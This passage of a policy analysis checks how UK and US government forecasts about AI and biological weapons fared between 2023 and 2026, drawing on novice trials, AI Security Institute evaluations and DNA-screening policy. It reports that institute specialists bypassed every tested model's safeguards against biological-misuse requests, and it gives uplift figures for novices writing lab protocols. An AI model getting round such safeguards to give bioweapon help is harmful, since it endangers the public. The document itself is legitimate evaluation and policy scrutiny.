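For biology, it matters a good deal which point in 2025 is used to judge the forecast. In January, the main public evidence was two trials from a year earlier, in which chatbots had given no statistically significant help. Over the next twelve months, a model outscored virologists on laboratory problems, two leading companies tightened their safeguards, and researchers used AI to write working virus genomes and found a weakness in DNA screening. An official who forecast little change could have looked right in January and complacent by December. Each claim is therefore worth checking twice, at the 18-month mark in April 2025 and at the end of December.

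### The biological claims

The table lists the claims in the order discussed below. The verdicts are the same for both dates, although the evidence for some changed between April and December.

| Claim | Stated likelihood | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can assemble knowledge for biological attacks | None given | By 2025 | Borne out |
| AI companies' safeguards vary in effectiveness | None given | Present | Borne out |
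| Physical supply chains remain an impediment | Almost certain (95–100%) | To 2025 | Borne out |
| Other barriers persist | None given | By 2025 | Borne out |
| Those barriers have been falling | None given | Past | Not checkable |
| AI could make them fall faster | None given ("could") | By 2025 | Not checkable |
| AI speeds up biotechnology | Realistic possibility (40–50%) | To 2025 | Not checkable |
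| The added risk from this comes later | Likely (55–75%) | Beyond 2025 | Not checkable |

The first claim was already true when it was published, in the weak sense that a chatbot could gather and explain public information about weapons. A search engine could also help someone do that, and in October 2023 nobody knew whether chatbots did it better than the tools people already had. The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, acknowledged that studies did not yet control for what people could find by searching the web.

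RAND and OpenAI made that comparison three months later and found no statistically significant gain. By April 2025 Anthropic had reported that novices with its model wrote somewhat better plans than novices without it, and by December both Anthropic and OpenAI had stopped assuming that their newest models were harmless in this respect. So the weak version of the claim held throughout, and the evidence for a stronger version grew during 2025. These tests all concerned biology, so the verdict does not extend to the chemical and radiological weapons that the government's sentence also covers.

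The remark about safeguards accurately described the situation at the time. One of the two summer 2023 models that RAND tested refused so many questions that its users gave up on it.

#### Supply chains

The government's most confident judgement about biological risk was that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. No public evidence suggests that AI had removed the need for materials and equipment by April or December 2025, so the forecast was right and its Brier score is nearly perfect.

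The forecast was also very hard to get wrong. It would have held even if the impediment had shrunk by half, and would have failed only if would-be attackers had stopped having any trouble getting what they needed, which no one expected within 26 months. The closest thing to contrary evidence came in October 2025, when Wittmann and colleagues showed that some programs for screening synthetic DNA orders missed many AI-altered proteins. The software's makers had by then released updates that caught most of them, and synthetic DNA is only one of the things an attacker would need. The 2025 laboratory trial did not test whether materials were hard to obtain, because its organisers supplied them.

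Officials may have meant a stronger claim, for example that supply problems would stop most attackers. Nobody can check that claim, because although no AI-assisted biological attack in the period is publicly known, lack of skill, fear of arrest or lack of interest would explain this equally well.

In the document, this reassurance immediately follows a warning that generative AI "has the potential to enhance terrorist capabilities" in several areas, including weapons development and attack planning. Together, the two sentences are compatible with any outcome. If terrorists had carried out an attack with a chatbot's help, the warning would have looked correct, and the reassurance would still have been true because the attackers would have overcome an impediment. No such attack took place, so the reassurance looks sound, but this doesn't contradict the warning, which mentions only potential.

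#### Other barriers

The government named three other barriers that would persist: acquiring components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge. The best evidence concerns tacit knowledge. In the 2025 trial, about 95% of novices with unfiltered models and a stocked laboratory failed to complete the central tasks. They used newer models than anyone had in April 2025, so the barrier must have existed in April too. The evidence for December is a little weaker, because the trial's last session was in August and companies released better models in the autumn. The results came out in February 2026, so anyone checking this claim on either date would have had to rely on expert opinion.

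A later government publication does not overturn this verdict. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes AI systems as "crossing critical thresholds in 2025" and cites an announcement by Anthropic that they had been found to substantially increase the risk of severe misuse. But Anthropic acted as a precaution and had not shown that its model helped people with basic training. The barriers may have been lower by the end of 2025 than in 2023, but the company's decision does not establish that they had disappeared.

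Officials added that these barriers "have been falling and generative AI could accelerate this trend". They did not say which barriers had fallen, by how much or since when. Possible measures include the price of laboratory equipment, the availability of synthetic DNA and the share of beginners who can grow cells, and one could change while another stayed the same. Jefferson and colleagues had disputed similar claims about synthetic biology nine years earlier. The claim about generative AI depends on the barriers already falling and uses the word "could", so no result would count against it. If officials had written "will", the 2025 trial would have been relevant but not decisive, because its estimates allow for either a modest benefit or none.

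#### Biotechnology and later risks

The last two claims are about AI's effect on other fields. Officials saw a realistic possibility that, in the period to 2025, generative AI would speed up the development of "some of the technologies it converges with", giving quantum computing, novel materials, telecommunications and biotechnologies as examples. Because "some" need not include biotechnology, the forecast could come true even if generative AI had no effect on biology. Officials also gave no measure of the speed-up.

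A probability of 40–50% seems low for biotechnology. The discussion paper the government published the same day described narrow AI tools that could "already generate novel proteins", and two years later researchers used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody measured how much time the models saved, but these examples are at least signs that AI was speeding up parts of biology by the end of 2025, and probably by April. If the event did occur, the forecast scores about 0.30, though one outcome is a poor test of a probability near 45%.

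The final claim is that any increase in risk from these combinations "will likely be felt beyond 2025". This probably means that the increase would arrive after 2025, although it could also mean that it would last beyond 2025. The first reading implies that little extra risk would be felt by the end of that year. That appears correct if "felt" refers to people being harmed, since there is no publicly known case. It may not be correct if "felt" includes risks serious enough to need a response, because the discovery that AI-altered proteins could slip past DNA screening came in October 2025.

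The government also gave no date after 2025 by which its most important biological judgement could be proved wrong. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) still called an AI-assisted killer pathogen plausible but not likely. It reported a survey in which 272 researchers put the chance that AI's dangerous capabilities would lead to catastrophe by 2030 at 12%, and gave the same chance to AI-enabled weapons and mass harm. Those estimates cover much more than biology, but they include a probability and a year.

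### Forecasts about AI itself

Officials were more precise about AI development. They judged it unlikely (25–35%) that progress would slow in the period to 2025, and they were right. The clearest evidence is a METR measurement cited in the Government Office for Science's 2026 report. The length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. That period includes both checking dates. The office cautions that the measure covers only one type of work, but no plausible correction would change the result to a slowdown.

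They also judged it highly unlikely (10–20%) that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. This matters for biology because anyone can download an open model, remove its safeguards and use it unobserved. The strongest challenge to the forecast came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that it had trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs. The forecast still seems to have been right. In its 2026 report, the Government Office for Science says the gap between open and closed models might nearly close by 2030, which implies that closed models were still ahead.

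The third forecast was that AI was unlikely (25–35%) to "fully automate computer hacking by 2025". This also appears correct, although the evidence is less direct. In early 2026, models failed half of all 12-hour software tasks, so AI probably had not fully automated hacking a year earlier. The word "fully" also made the forecast more likely to be correct, since AI could have done most of a hacker's work without proving it wrong.

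Taking the midpoint of each range gives the three forecasts an average Brier score of about 0.07, far better than the 0.25 from assigning every outcome a 50% probability. Three forecasts are too few to prove skill, and each time officials predicted that something would not happen within a short period, which is usually correct. Still, readers could have acted on these forecasts in 2023 and can now check whether they were right.

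### Why the biological claims were vaguer

Officials' hedging was probably not an attempt to avoid blame. They gave both a probability and a date in their AI forecasts on hacking and open models, where a mistake would have been just as embarrassing.

A better explanation is that they had almost nothing to base a biological forecast on. AI companies announce their models and publish test scores, so an official in 2023 could draw a trend from several years of data, but nobody had yet run a controlled trial of whether chatbots helped people with biological tasks. The references in the main discussion paper show how little evidence there was. Six of the footnotes in its section on biology and chemistry cite a single report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and each describes that report as "forthcoming". The government relied on this report, which readers could not look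 up on publication day, for its claims that chatbots could give instructions for laboratory work and that significant barriers remained.

The short time frame also suited biology badly. Officials wrote that they stopped at 2025 because AI was changing quickly and experts disagreed about how to measure it. That limit is sensible for software, where a new model can change what criminals do within weeks. But officials thought the added risk in biology would probably come after 2025, so the forecast left out the years that mattered most.

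Secrecy may also have played a part. The officials had access to intelligence and would not have wanted to tell a terrorist group which of its problems was hardest to solve. But they could have made a testable forecast without revealing anything about weapons. For example, they could have written that by the end of 2025, untrained people with a chatbot were unlikely to complete harmless laboratory tasks twice as often as those with only the internet. Testing this would require a larger trial than the one in 2025, whose main result was too imprecise to rule out a doubling.

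### The discussion paper

The main discussion paper covers biology in more detail than its annex. Eight outside experts commented on it, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, and the government stated that the paper represented neither official policy nor the panel's views. The paper reports that experts disagree about how much AI would increase biological risk. The government wrote that leading models in 2023 had "some ability to design and troubleshoot laboratory experiments" and could send instructions to laboratory robots. It also discussed biological design tools, which the annex had left out, and warned that developers often release them openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply.

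The paper makes two judgements about the timing of biological risks. The first is that, as of October 2023, the effect of AI systems on biological and chemical security was "still limited". This has held up well, since the RAND and OpenAI trials of that year's models found no clear benefit. Neither trial could rule out a moderate benefit, but that would be consistent with a "limited" effect.

The second judgement is that "anticipated near-future capabilities have the potential" to increase what people could do with dual-use science, meaning research that can serve harmful as well as peaceful ends. The government did not define "near-future". Some of what it anticipated had arrived by the end of 2025, as models became much better at solving laboratory problems, which the virology test showed. This improvement may or may not have made anyone more able to cause harm. The judgement holds in either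 case because it refers only to potential, so it cannot be checked at either date.

The government also described supply chains differently in the two documents. In the annex, it said they would almost certainly continue to hinder attackers. In the discussion paper, it warned that current AI posed particular risks where biological and chemical supply chains "already feature vulnerabilities", and it cited a study in which chatbots gave advice on obtaining materials. Both can be true, since supply chains can hinder attackers and still have vulnerabilities, but the annex alone gives a more reassuring picture than the two documents together.

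In the annex, officials also wrote that generative AI would almost certainly continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated people "seeking to conduct previously unattainable attacks". They meant attacks of every kind, and most of their examples were digital. The discussion paper repeats this wording, citing the annex, immediately after a sentence about cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of biological or chemical weapons. A reader could easily conclude that the government was at least 95% sure AI would make biological weapons easier for amateurs to obtain, but no sentence in the annex supports that.

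Officials went further in the annex's summary than in its main text on this point, writing that AI would almost certainly "enable" such people to carry out attacks that had been beyond them. That may well be right for fraud or hacking. If applied to biological attacks, the claim was not borne out at either date, because the public record contains no such attack.

### The scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science wrote the third paper, *Future risks of frontier AI*, and consulted more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The paper looks ahead to 2030 with five scenarios for how AI might develop. The office avoided forecasts, calling quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" that often overestimates or underestimates technological progress.

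To build the scenarios, the office picked five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It gave each one two extreme outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations. It then removed the combinations whose outcomes made no sense together, leaving 13, and asked experts to vote for the five that were most varied and informative. The experts were not choosing the most likely futures, so a scenario's selection does not show how probable it is.

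Biological weapons appear in one of the five scenarios, "Unpredictable advanced AI". In it, open-source developers in the late 2020s combine several AI systems into agents that plan and carry out complex tasks on their own, and release them with few safety measures. Attacks on computer networks become more frequent and severe. In 2030, the intelligence services begin to learn that terrorists are using the agents to try to make biological weapons.

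The office stated that its scenarios, including the one set in 2030, are not predictions. In the 2030 scenario, terrorists are trying to make a weapon but have not succeeded. The story depends on open-source developers producing the breakthrough, although most of the experts the office consulted thought that open models would not catch up with the leading companies. The office deliberately left out any new government action and any largely pleasant future because it wanted policymakers to test their plans against difficult conditions. Because the scenario has no probability attached, it cannot be checked as a forecast, even in 2030.

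The scenario still shows what officials and their advisers found plausible. They set the attempts at the end of the decade, after a major advance in AI agents, rather than in 2025 or 2026. That fits the annex, in which officials expected the added biological risk after 2025. At least one part of the scenario began early. By 2026 the same office was describing AI systems that could plan and carry out long tasks with little human help, but it attributed the advance to leading models in general, not to an open-source breakthrough.

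The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the full version of the scenarios, is dated January 2024, but the government published it 15 months later, in April 2025. It was the additional annex that changed the date on the forecast's web page. In the document, the office warned that experts had prepared and reviewed the scenarios quickly for the Bletchley summit and that parts might soon be out of date.

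### Reactions in late 2023

Some early coverage left out the qualifications. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* said generative AI could "even assist terrorists in planning biological or chemical attacks" and did not mention supply chains or any other barrier. *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, said the discussion paper looked like "a pretty good primer on AI risk", though the writer admitted they had not read all of it.

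Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued in a speech that week that uncertainty was a reason to wait before legislating. He said the UK would not "rush to regulate" and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The biological claims gave him some support, since they were too vague for anyone to draft a precise rule from them. But their vagueness supports the opposite view equally well, because officials who do not know when a danger will arrive cannot be sure there is time to wait.

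The discussion paper acknowledges that some experts thought certain AI risks were overstated. In the scenarios paper, the Government Office for Science warned that it would be "inefficient" to concentrate on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear, near-term ones. Biological weapons are hard to place in this debate because the possible harm is very large but the evidence in 2023 was thin.

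The most substantial independent assessment came in December 2023 from a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) reviewed published work and interviewed more than 50 experts from government, universities, industry and civil society for *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*. They agreed with the government that AI would mostly amplify existing risks, and hoped this view would "dampen unwarranted hysteria". They also agreed that chatbots could make hard-to-find information about attacks easier to reach, and thought the danger would grow if developers connected models to equipment that could act in the physical world.

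The government listed tacit knowledge among the barriers to attackers but used its strongest wording for supply chains. Janjeva and colleagues instead emphasised skill, describing "a significant technical leap from prompting a chatbot to synthesising lethal materials", and concluded that this limited what generative AI could do for people with little training. The 2025 laboratory trial supports their emphasis, since nearly all of the novices failed even with the supply problem removed.

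## How the UK government revised its view, 2024 to 2026

A month after publishing its 2023 forecast, the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, which could replace some of the guesswork in such forecasts with tests. The institute, renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, has evaluated more than 30 leading AI models. It shared its results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies until December 2025, when it published its first broad public account, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government promised "hard numbers" in a debate "often driven by speculation" in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

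The numbers measure what AI models can do, not the probability of an attack, and no public British document since 2023 has estimated that probability.

### What the institute tests

Some of AISI's tests involve only the model. These include two private question sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. The questions cover experiment design, laboratory technique, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Keeping them private makes the answers less likely to appear in models' training data.

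AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. AI graders score each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential and would fail. To check the scores, AISI had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory.

Novice studies measure how much AI helps beginners, so their results depend on the people as well as the model. A beginner may ask the wrong question or fail to spot a bad answer. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices using AI scored far below the newest models working alone.

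AISI set its expert baseline by putting its questions to people with doctorates in relevant subjects or equivalent professional experience. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The scores are low partly because AISI wanted difficult questions. But AISI counts four or more years in biosecurity policy as equivalent experience, and someone with that background may never have worked in a laboratory. AISI also doesn't say how many experts took part. "Better than PhD-level experts" therefore means better than this group's average on these questions.

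### How models compare with experts

| Test | Expert baseline | First model above it | Best models by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 | Up to 60% above baseline |
| Laboratory troubleshooting questions (biology baseline) | 44% | Mid-2024 | Almost 90% above baseline |
| Troubleshooting from photographs (three tasks) | 42%, 48% and 64% | Mid-2025 | Above baseline |

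The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. A model 60% above a baseline of 38% answers about 61% of the biology questions correctly, a lead of 23 percentage points. The best models of 2022 were about 40% below the same baseline, so they answered roughly 23% correctly.

Models thus overtook the experts in biology within a few months of the 2023 forecast. It is less clear when officials learned this, because AISI's charts plot each result at the model's release date, and the test may have come later.

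AISI says in its summary that current systems are up to 90% better than experts at "providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments", meaning hands-on laboratory work, but it measured written answers to set questions, which AI models graded. If those graders favour the way AI models write, the lead is smaller than it looks. AISI says that checking its automatic graders is still a significant part of its work.

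The photographs bring the test closer to a beginner's situation. Someone still has to notice the problem and take the picture, but they no longer have to describe it in words. Having to do so was one of the limits of the virology test. AISI based these questions on problems that novices meet when they follow a protocol, such as contamination or an instrument reading they can't interpret, and worded them as a novice might. Until shortly before mid-2025, the models' advice was far worse than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory could give.

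Models did worse when they had to complete longer tasks alone. AISI asked them to design plasmids, small circles of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. They could find the sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to finish a design, for example because they joined the parts in the wrong order. AISI still thinks AI help might cut this work from weeks to days.

### Protocols and help for novices

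Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024. AISI says they can now do so in seconds and adapt the instructions to the reader's level of knowledge, whereas an expert would need several hours.

The most important figure for the 2023 forecast comes from a study in which people without a scientific background had to write a protocol for viral recovery, a laboratory procedure for producing virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) for those with a leading model as for those with only the internet. This is a marked change from the models of 2023, for which RAND and OpenAI had found no statistically significant benefit.

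The practical difference behind "4.7 times the odds", which is not the same as "4.7 times as many people", depends on success rates that AISI doesn't give. If 10% of the internet group succeeded, the figure implies that about 34% succeeded with AI. If half of the internet group succeeded, it implies about 82% with AI.

AISI doesn't state the sample size either, but if the interval is an ordinary 95% interval from a simple comparison of two groups, the study must have included at least about 260 protocols. Some participants may have written more than one, but the study probably still had much more data than the plan-writing trials of early 2024, and its result is unlikely to be due to chance.

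There is still a large gap between writing a workable protocol and carrying it out, and AISI covers the lab work in two sentences, without figures. It says that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a language model, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The first statement would be true even if only a few people had succeeded, and AISI doesn't say how people without a model did. The second could mean that the models helped, or that more motivated people both used them more and worked harder.

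The 2025 novice trial, published two months later with full data, gives little support to either claim. AISI's studies and the trial may have used different tasks and models, so AISI could be right about its own participants. Until AISI publishes the details, the novice trial deserves more weight.

### Safeguards

AISI also tests whether companies' safeguards would stop a user from getting dangerous help. Its specialists have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have tested. They needed ten minutes to get answers to requests about biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours with another released six months later. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

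Safeguards have improved, but unevenly. Those on some recent systems are still easy to defeat, and open models are the hardest to protect. AISI found almost no link between a model's capability and how well its safeguards hold.

AISI estimates that open models are four to eight months behind the leading closed models. If the lag is the same in biology, strong safeguards on the best commercial model would restrict access to its capabilities for less than a year before a freely available model could do the same things. But the estimate is based on general tests and software tasks, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

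### What the results do not show

AISI writes that its report "should not be read as a forecast" and that its tests don't capture everything that determines real-world effects. Models may do worse in the real world, where cost and delays matter, than in a controlled test. They may also do better than AISI found, because its staff often can't retrain a model for a task and don't always give it the best tools or the most computing time.

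AISI names no models or companies, and it withholds the details of its riskiest tests to prevent misuse. This is reasonable, but it means that outsiders can't repeat the work, for example by rerunning the protocol study on a newer model to see whether the 4.7 figure has risen.

AISI mainly evaluates large language models, so its results are little help in judging Sandbrink's concern about biological design tools in expert hands.

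AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions. In July 2026 the government promised a second edition within twelve months and said it would further assess what leading models can do in biology. That edition does not appear to have come out by mid-November 2026, so the public British figures cover only models released by October 2025. Companies have since released much stronger models.

### AI in the Biological Security Strategy

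The *UK Biological Security Strategy*, the government's main policy on biological threats, came out in June 2023, four months before the AI forecast. It aims to make the country resilient to these threats by 2030, and covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. Two progress reports have followed, and their language about AI changes noticeably.

The first was the UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report June 2023* (2025), which covers the two years to June 2025. In the foreword, the minister Pat McFadden presented AI as an opportunity, saying that the strategy included more research in areas such as AI to "unlock new biosecurity solutions" and help the economy grow. In the main text, officials wrote that AI-enabled scientific tools and engineering biology offer significant opportunities for medicine but "have the potential to introduce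 new risks of misuse".

This is the same kind of wording as in 2023, and nothing could prove it wrong. It was also cautious for July 2025, two months after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. However, officials reported that the UK now had a permanent capability to evaluate how AI could assist chemical and biological misuse, and that it had helped companies set their own risk thresholds.

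The second report, the *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), described the risk in the present tense. It stated in July 2026 that recent advances were "giving greater access to the necessary skills and knowledge" for high-risk research at low cost, and that this gave hostile actors new opportunities to pursue biological weapons. It listed the convergence of AI and biology among near-term developments, separate from more distant concerns.

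Officials cited no study for the claim about access, and the evidence available at the time supported half of it. AISI's protocol study suggests that AI gives untrained people better access to knowledge, but the novice trial found no clear sign that it gives them the skill to finish the work. The claim covers DNA synthesis, sequencing and laboratory robots as well as AI, so readers cannot tell how much of the change officials attributed to AI. Elsewhere in the document, officials wrote more tentatively that technology "may" aid malicious actors.

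The opportunities had also become more concrete. Officials credited a University of Cambridge team with the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. They described how the UK Health Security Agency, England's public health body, uses AI to study drug-resistant tuberculosis and to predict which bird flu strains might infect people. The government also announced £115 million for defences against threats from AI, some of it to improve biological security.

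None of the hostile acts in the 2026 report involved AI, as far as officials disclosed. The main example was the death of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The UK and four other European countries concluded that Russia had poisoned him with a toxin.

The UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) nevertheless list "Mitigating risk of AI use to develop bioweapons" among the strategy's achievements. This may refer to AISI's work with companies on safeguards, which made some models harder to misuse. But the government has published no estimate of the risk before or after that work, so readers can't judge how much the risk has fallen.

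### The National Risk Register

In the National Risk Register, the government publicly lists serious emergencies that could affect the country and assesses the likelihood and impact of each. If officials judged that AI had made a deliberate biological attack more likely, the register would be the natural place to record it.

Neither progress report gives the Register's likelihood for a deliberate attack, mentions a change in it or connects it to AI. In the 2026 foreword, the minister Darren Jones wrote that biological risks "regularly top" the Register, but the phrase covers natural pandemics as well as attacks, and his next sentence is about COVID-19. The 2025 report mentions biological risks that the Register rates as catastrophic, which is a judgement about impact rather than likelihood.

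The 2025 report includes one broad statement about likelihood, that biological dangers to the country are "more likely" and more varied in the years to 2030. The statement gives no figure and again covers disease outbreaks and accidents.

### Plans to regulate gene synthesis

In 2024 the government published voluntary guidance on screening gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order. In August 2026, Bloomberg reported that ministers wanted to go further. The Star published the article as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

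According to unnamed people familiar with the plans, one option was to amend existing laws to require screening. Laboratories would have to verify that their customers were legitimate and report worrying requests to the authorities. Ministers were also considering whether to intervene in partnerships between AI companies and universities that hold large genome datasets.

The reason given was officials' growing concern that a lack of global safeguards could make it easier to create biological weapons with AI. They cited no attempted attack or particular test result, and did not say when the danger would arrive. On the record, a government spokesperson referred only to "risks posed by emerging technologies" and said ministers were "actively weighing" what more they might need to do.

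The plan was less new than the coverage suggested, because the government had already said in July 2025 that it would make the voluntary guidance compulsory if that proved "necessary and appropriate". A year later it promised to decide within twelve months whether to do so, and to look at options for legislation on the risks of AI-enabled biology. It had surveyed suppliers and users on whether they followed the guidance, but left the results out of its progress report. Low compliance would have been a good reason to legislate, regardless of what AI could do.

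Political changes may have slowed the work. Keir Starmer's government issued the July 2026 report, and by August Andy Burnham was prime minister. One of his first decisions was to disband the technology department, which had written the screening guidance and was responsible for this part of the strategy. No gene synthesis bill appears to have followed by mid-November 2026.

The government instead announced funding for a new research body on 24 October 2026, in the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). The lab will receive £100 million of public money, and WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports a further £65 million for monitoring disease and developing treatments. OpenAI and Anthropic have pledged up to £200 million between them, largely in credits for using their own models. Reid's *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*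 (2026), which misprints pounds as euros, reports that AISI will get about £120 million extra.

The lab will focus at first on detecting outbreaks earlier and speeding up vaccines and treatments, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. These are sensible priorities for a government that doesn't know when an AI-enabled attack might come, because they would also help against a natural pandemic. They can't replace screening DNA orders, however, because they don't stop anyone from ordering dangerous DNA.

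Meanwhile, a US policy of 5 November 2026 requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen customers and orders, according to a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). This could affect Britain even without a British law. Hopkins (2026) argued a few months earlier, in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. A British supplier with no American customers would not have this incentive.

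### What became of the 2023 judgements

Neither AISI's report nor the two progress reports mention the 2023 forecast, so officials have never formally confirmed or withdrawn it. The text below compares what they wrote in 2023 with what they have written or measured since.

| Judgement in 2023 | Later official position | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI can assemble knowledge for biological attacks | Novices with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol | Confirmed and strengthened |
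| Companies' safeguards vary | Specialists needed ten minutes for one model and over seven hours for another | Confirmed |
| Supply chains will almost certainly remain an impediment | Not repeated; ministers consider compulsory DNA screening | Dropped without comment |
| Barriers such as tacit knowledge will persist | Some barriers "are eroding"; access to skills is greater | Replaced without comment |
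| AI could make the barriers fall faster | New technology, including AI, is widening access | Restated as fact |
| Added risk will likely come after 2025 | Biological threats have become "more significant and complex" | Compatible, but not mentioned |

The most important change concerns tacit knowledge. In 2023 officials listed it as a barrier that would last. In December 2025 AISI wrote that "some of the barriers limiting risky research to trained specialists are eroding". The two statements are compatible, since a barrier can erode for years before it fails, but they give very different impressions. Published evidence supports the new wording well for written advice but poorly for laboratory work, though AISI may have better evidence in its unpublished laboratory studies.

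The government's view of supply chains is clearer from its policy than from its documents. Screening DNA orders is useful only if attackers still need to buy from a supplier who could refuse them, so ministers considering compulsory screening presumably still believe that supply chains are an obstacle. They also seem to think the obstacle is too weak to leave to voluntary guidance. This view is less reassuring than the one in the 2023 forecast, and no official has stated it publicly.

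The government's wording has shifted in more than one direction. In July 2026 officials wrote that new technology was giving people greater access to skills and knowledge. Three months later, announcing the new lab, they wrote that AI "could lower barriers to harmful activity", which is close to the language of 2023. They also wrote in that announcement that AI systems "create new biological risks", whereas the 2023 forecast was that AI would mostly amplify existing ones. AISI has published no new evidence that explains either change, so these small shifts in phrasing don't reliably indicate a changed assessment.

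The later documents also give no likelihood ratings for AI and biology, such as "almost certain" or "realistic possibility", and no year by which officials expect AI to make an attack more likely. Officials may still make such estimates in private. The government reported in 2025 that it had created an "all source" threat assessment for chemical, biological and radiological security, and it says it can't disclose some of its work for national security reasons.

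## The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) in December 2021 to study how advances in biotechnology would affect American defence. As an advisory body, it can only propose laws. In January 2024 its staff made several claims about AI and biological weapons. Unlike the British officials who wrote the 2023 forecast, they listed their sources, so readers can check the evidence for the claims as well as how long they remained accurate.

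### How the commission works

The commission is an independent part of the legislative branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). Its members are two senators, two representatives and eight people from outside Congress, including Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google. Congress gave it ten topics to consider. One was the risk of military use of biotechnology, and most of the others concerned competition, research, workers and standards.

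The commission first met officially in April 2023 and then every four to six weeks. By November 2023 it had consulted about 174 companies and industry associations, 60 government bodies, and 33 colleges and universities, according to NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023). It planned to leave most work on defence against biological weapons to other advisory groups, but was interested in whether new technologies, especially in combination, raise or lower the barriers to making such weapons.

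### The staff papers of January 2024

The commission's staff published a series of short white papers on the use of AI in biology, which they called "AIxBio". The expert commissioners advised them, but White Papers 1 and 3 include a notice that the content does not necessarily represent the commission's official positions. White Paper 4 is closer to policy because, according to its notice, it contains ideas the commission was considering as it worked toward official recommendations.

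The papers still had some influence. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, included them in the background reading for participants in an April 2024 workshop on AI and automated laboratories (National Academies, *Workshop Background Reading*, 2024).

*Risks of AIxBio* (2024), White Paper 3 by NSCEB staff, told policymakers to consider the type of AI tool and the user's skill and intent. Its table combined tool type with user skill.

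| User | Large language models | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Can gather and summarise known information. Risk: the user may wrongly believe they know everything needed for a weapon | Probably out of reach. Risk: "None of concern currently" |
| Expert | Can help fix experiments and suggest ideas. Risk: "None of concern currently" | Can shorten research. Risk: more harmful pathogens, designs that screening misses, and a small chance of accidental harm |

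The staff saw serious danger only where experts used design tools. They listed one risk from amateurs using chatbots, which was that overconfidence might lead someone to try but would not help them succeed.

The staff sorted some benefits and risks oddly. They listed help in thinking of ways to develop or spread new pathogens or toxins among the "advantages" of language models for experts. That is an advantage only to someone who wants a weapon, or perhaps to someone planning a defence against one. If the staff had included intent in the table, they would probably have moved this item to the risks, and the risk entry for experts could not have read "None of concern currently".

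### Sources for the claims, and how they have aged

The table follows the order of the discussion below. The last column reflects the evidence available by November 2026.

| Claim in January 2024 | Source the staff cited | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models offer nothing beyond the internet | A magazine article and the RAND trial | Expired |
| They do not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon | The same two | Unsettled |
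| They cannot provide hands-on training | None | Still stands, but is less reassuring |
| Experts who use them raise no current concern | A Georgetown University explainer, for the whole table | Expired |
| Chatbots that steer design tools for amateurs are far off | None | Expired for the technology, untested for amateurs |
| Nobody has shown that AI-generated sequences can produce a harmful agent | None | Still stands in published research |

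The staff's main conclusion was that "at this time" language models "do not significantly increase" the risk that someone will create a biological weapon. They reasoned that chatbots gave no information or guidance on laboratory work beyond what was already online. They cited the RAND trial and a November 2023 article in *Foreign Policy*.

That small trial of written plans was weak support for such a broad conclusion, especially the part about laboratory work. There is also a gap in the reasoning, because information can be online and still be hard for a beginner to find, understand or apply. A chatbot that helps with any of those steps provides uplift even if it reveals nothing new.

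The claim about information was out of date by the end of 2025, when AISI published its study of novices writing laboratory protocols. The conclusion about weapons is harder to judge, because the 2025 laboratory trial did not settle whether chatbots help novices with the practical work. No one has shown that the conclusion is false, but the staff's argument no longer supports it.

The commission gave no source for its statement that a language model cannot supply the extensive laboratory training needed to alter a virus. The statement has still held up well, since nearly all the novices in the 2025 trial failed. But it is less reassuring now that models can diagnose problems from photographs, which is part of a human supervisor's job.

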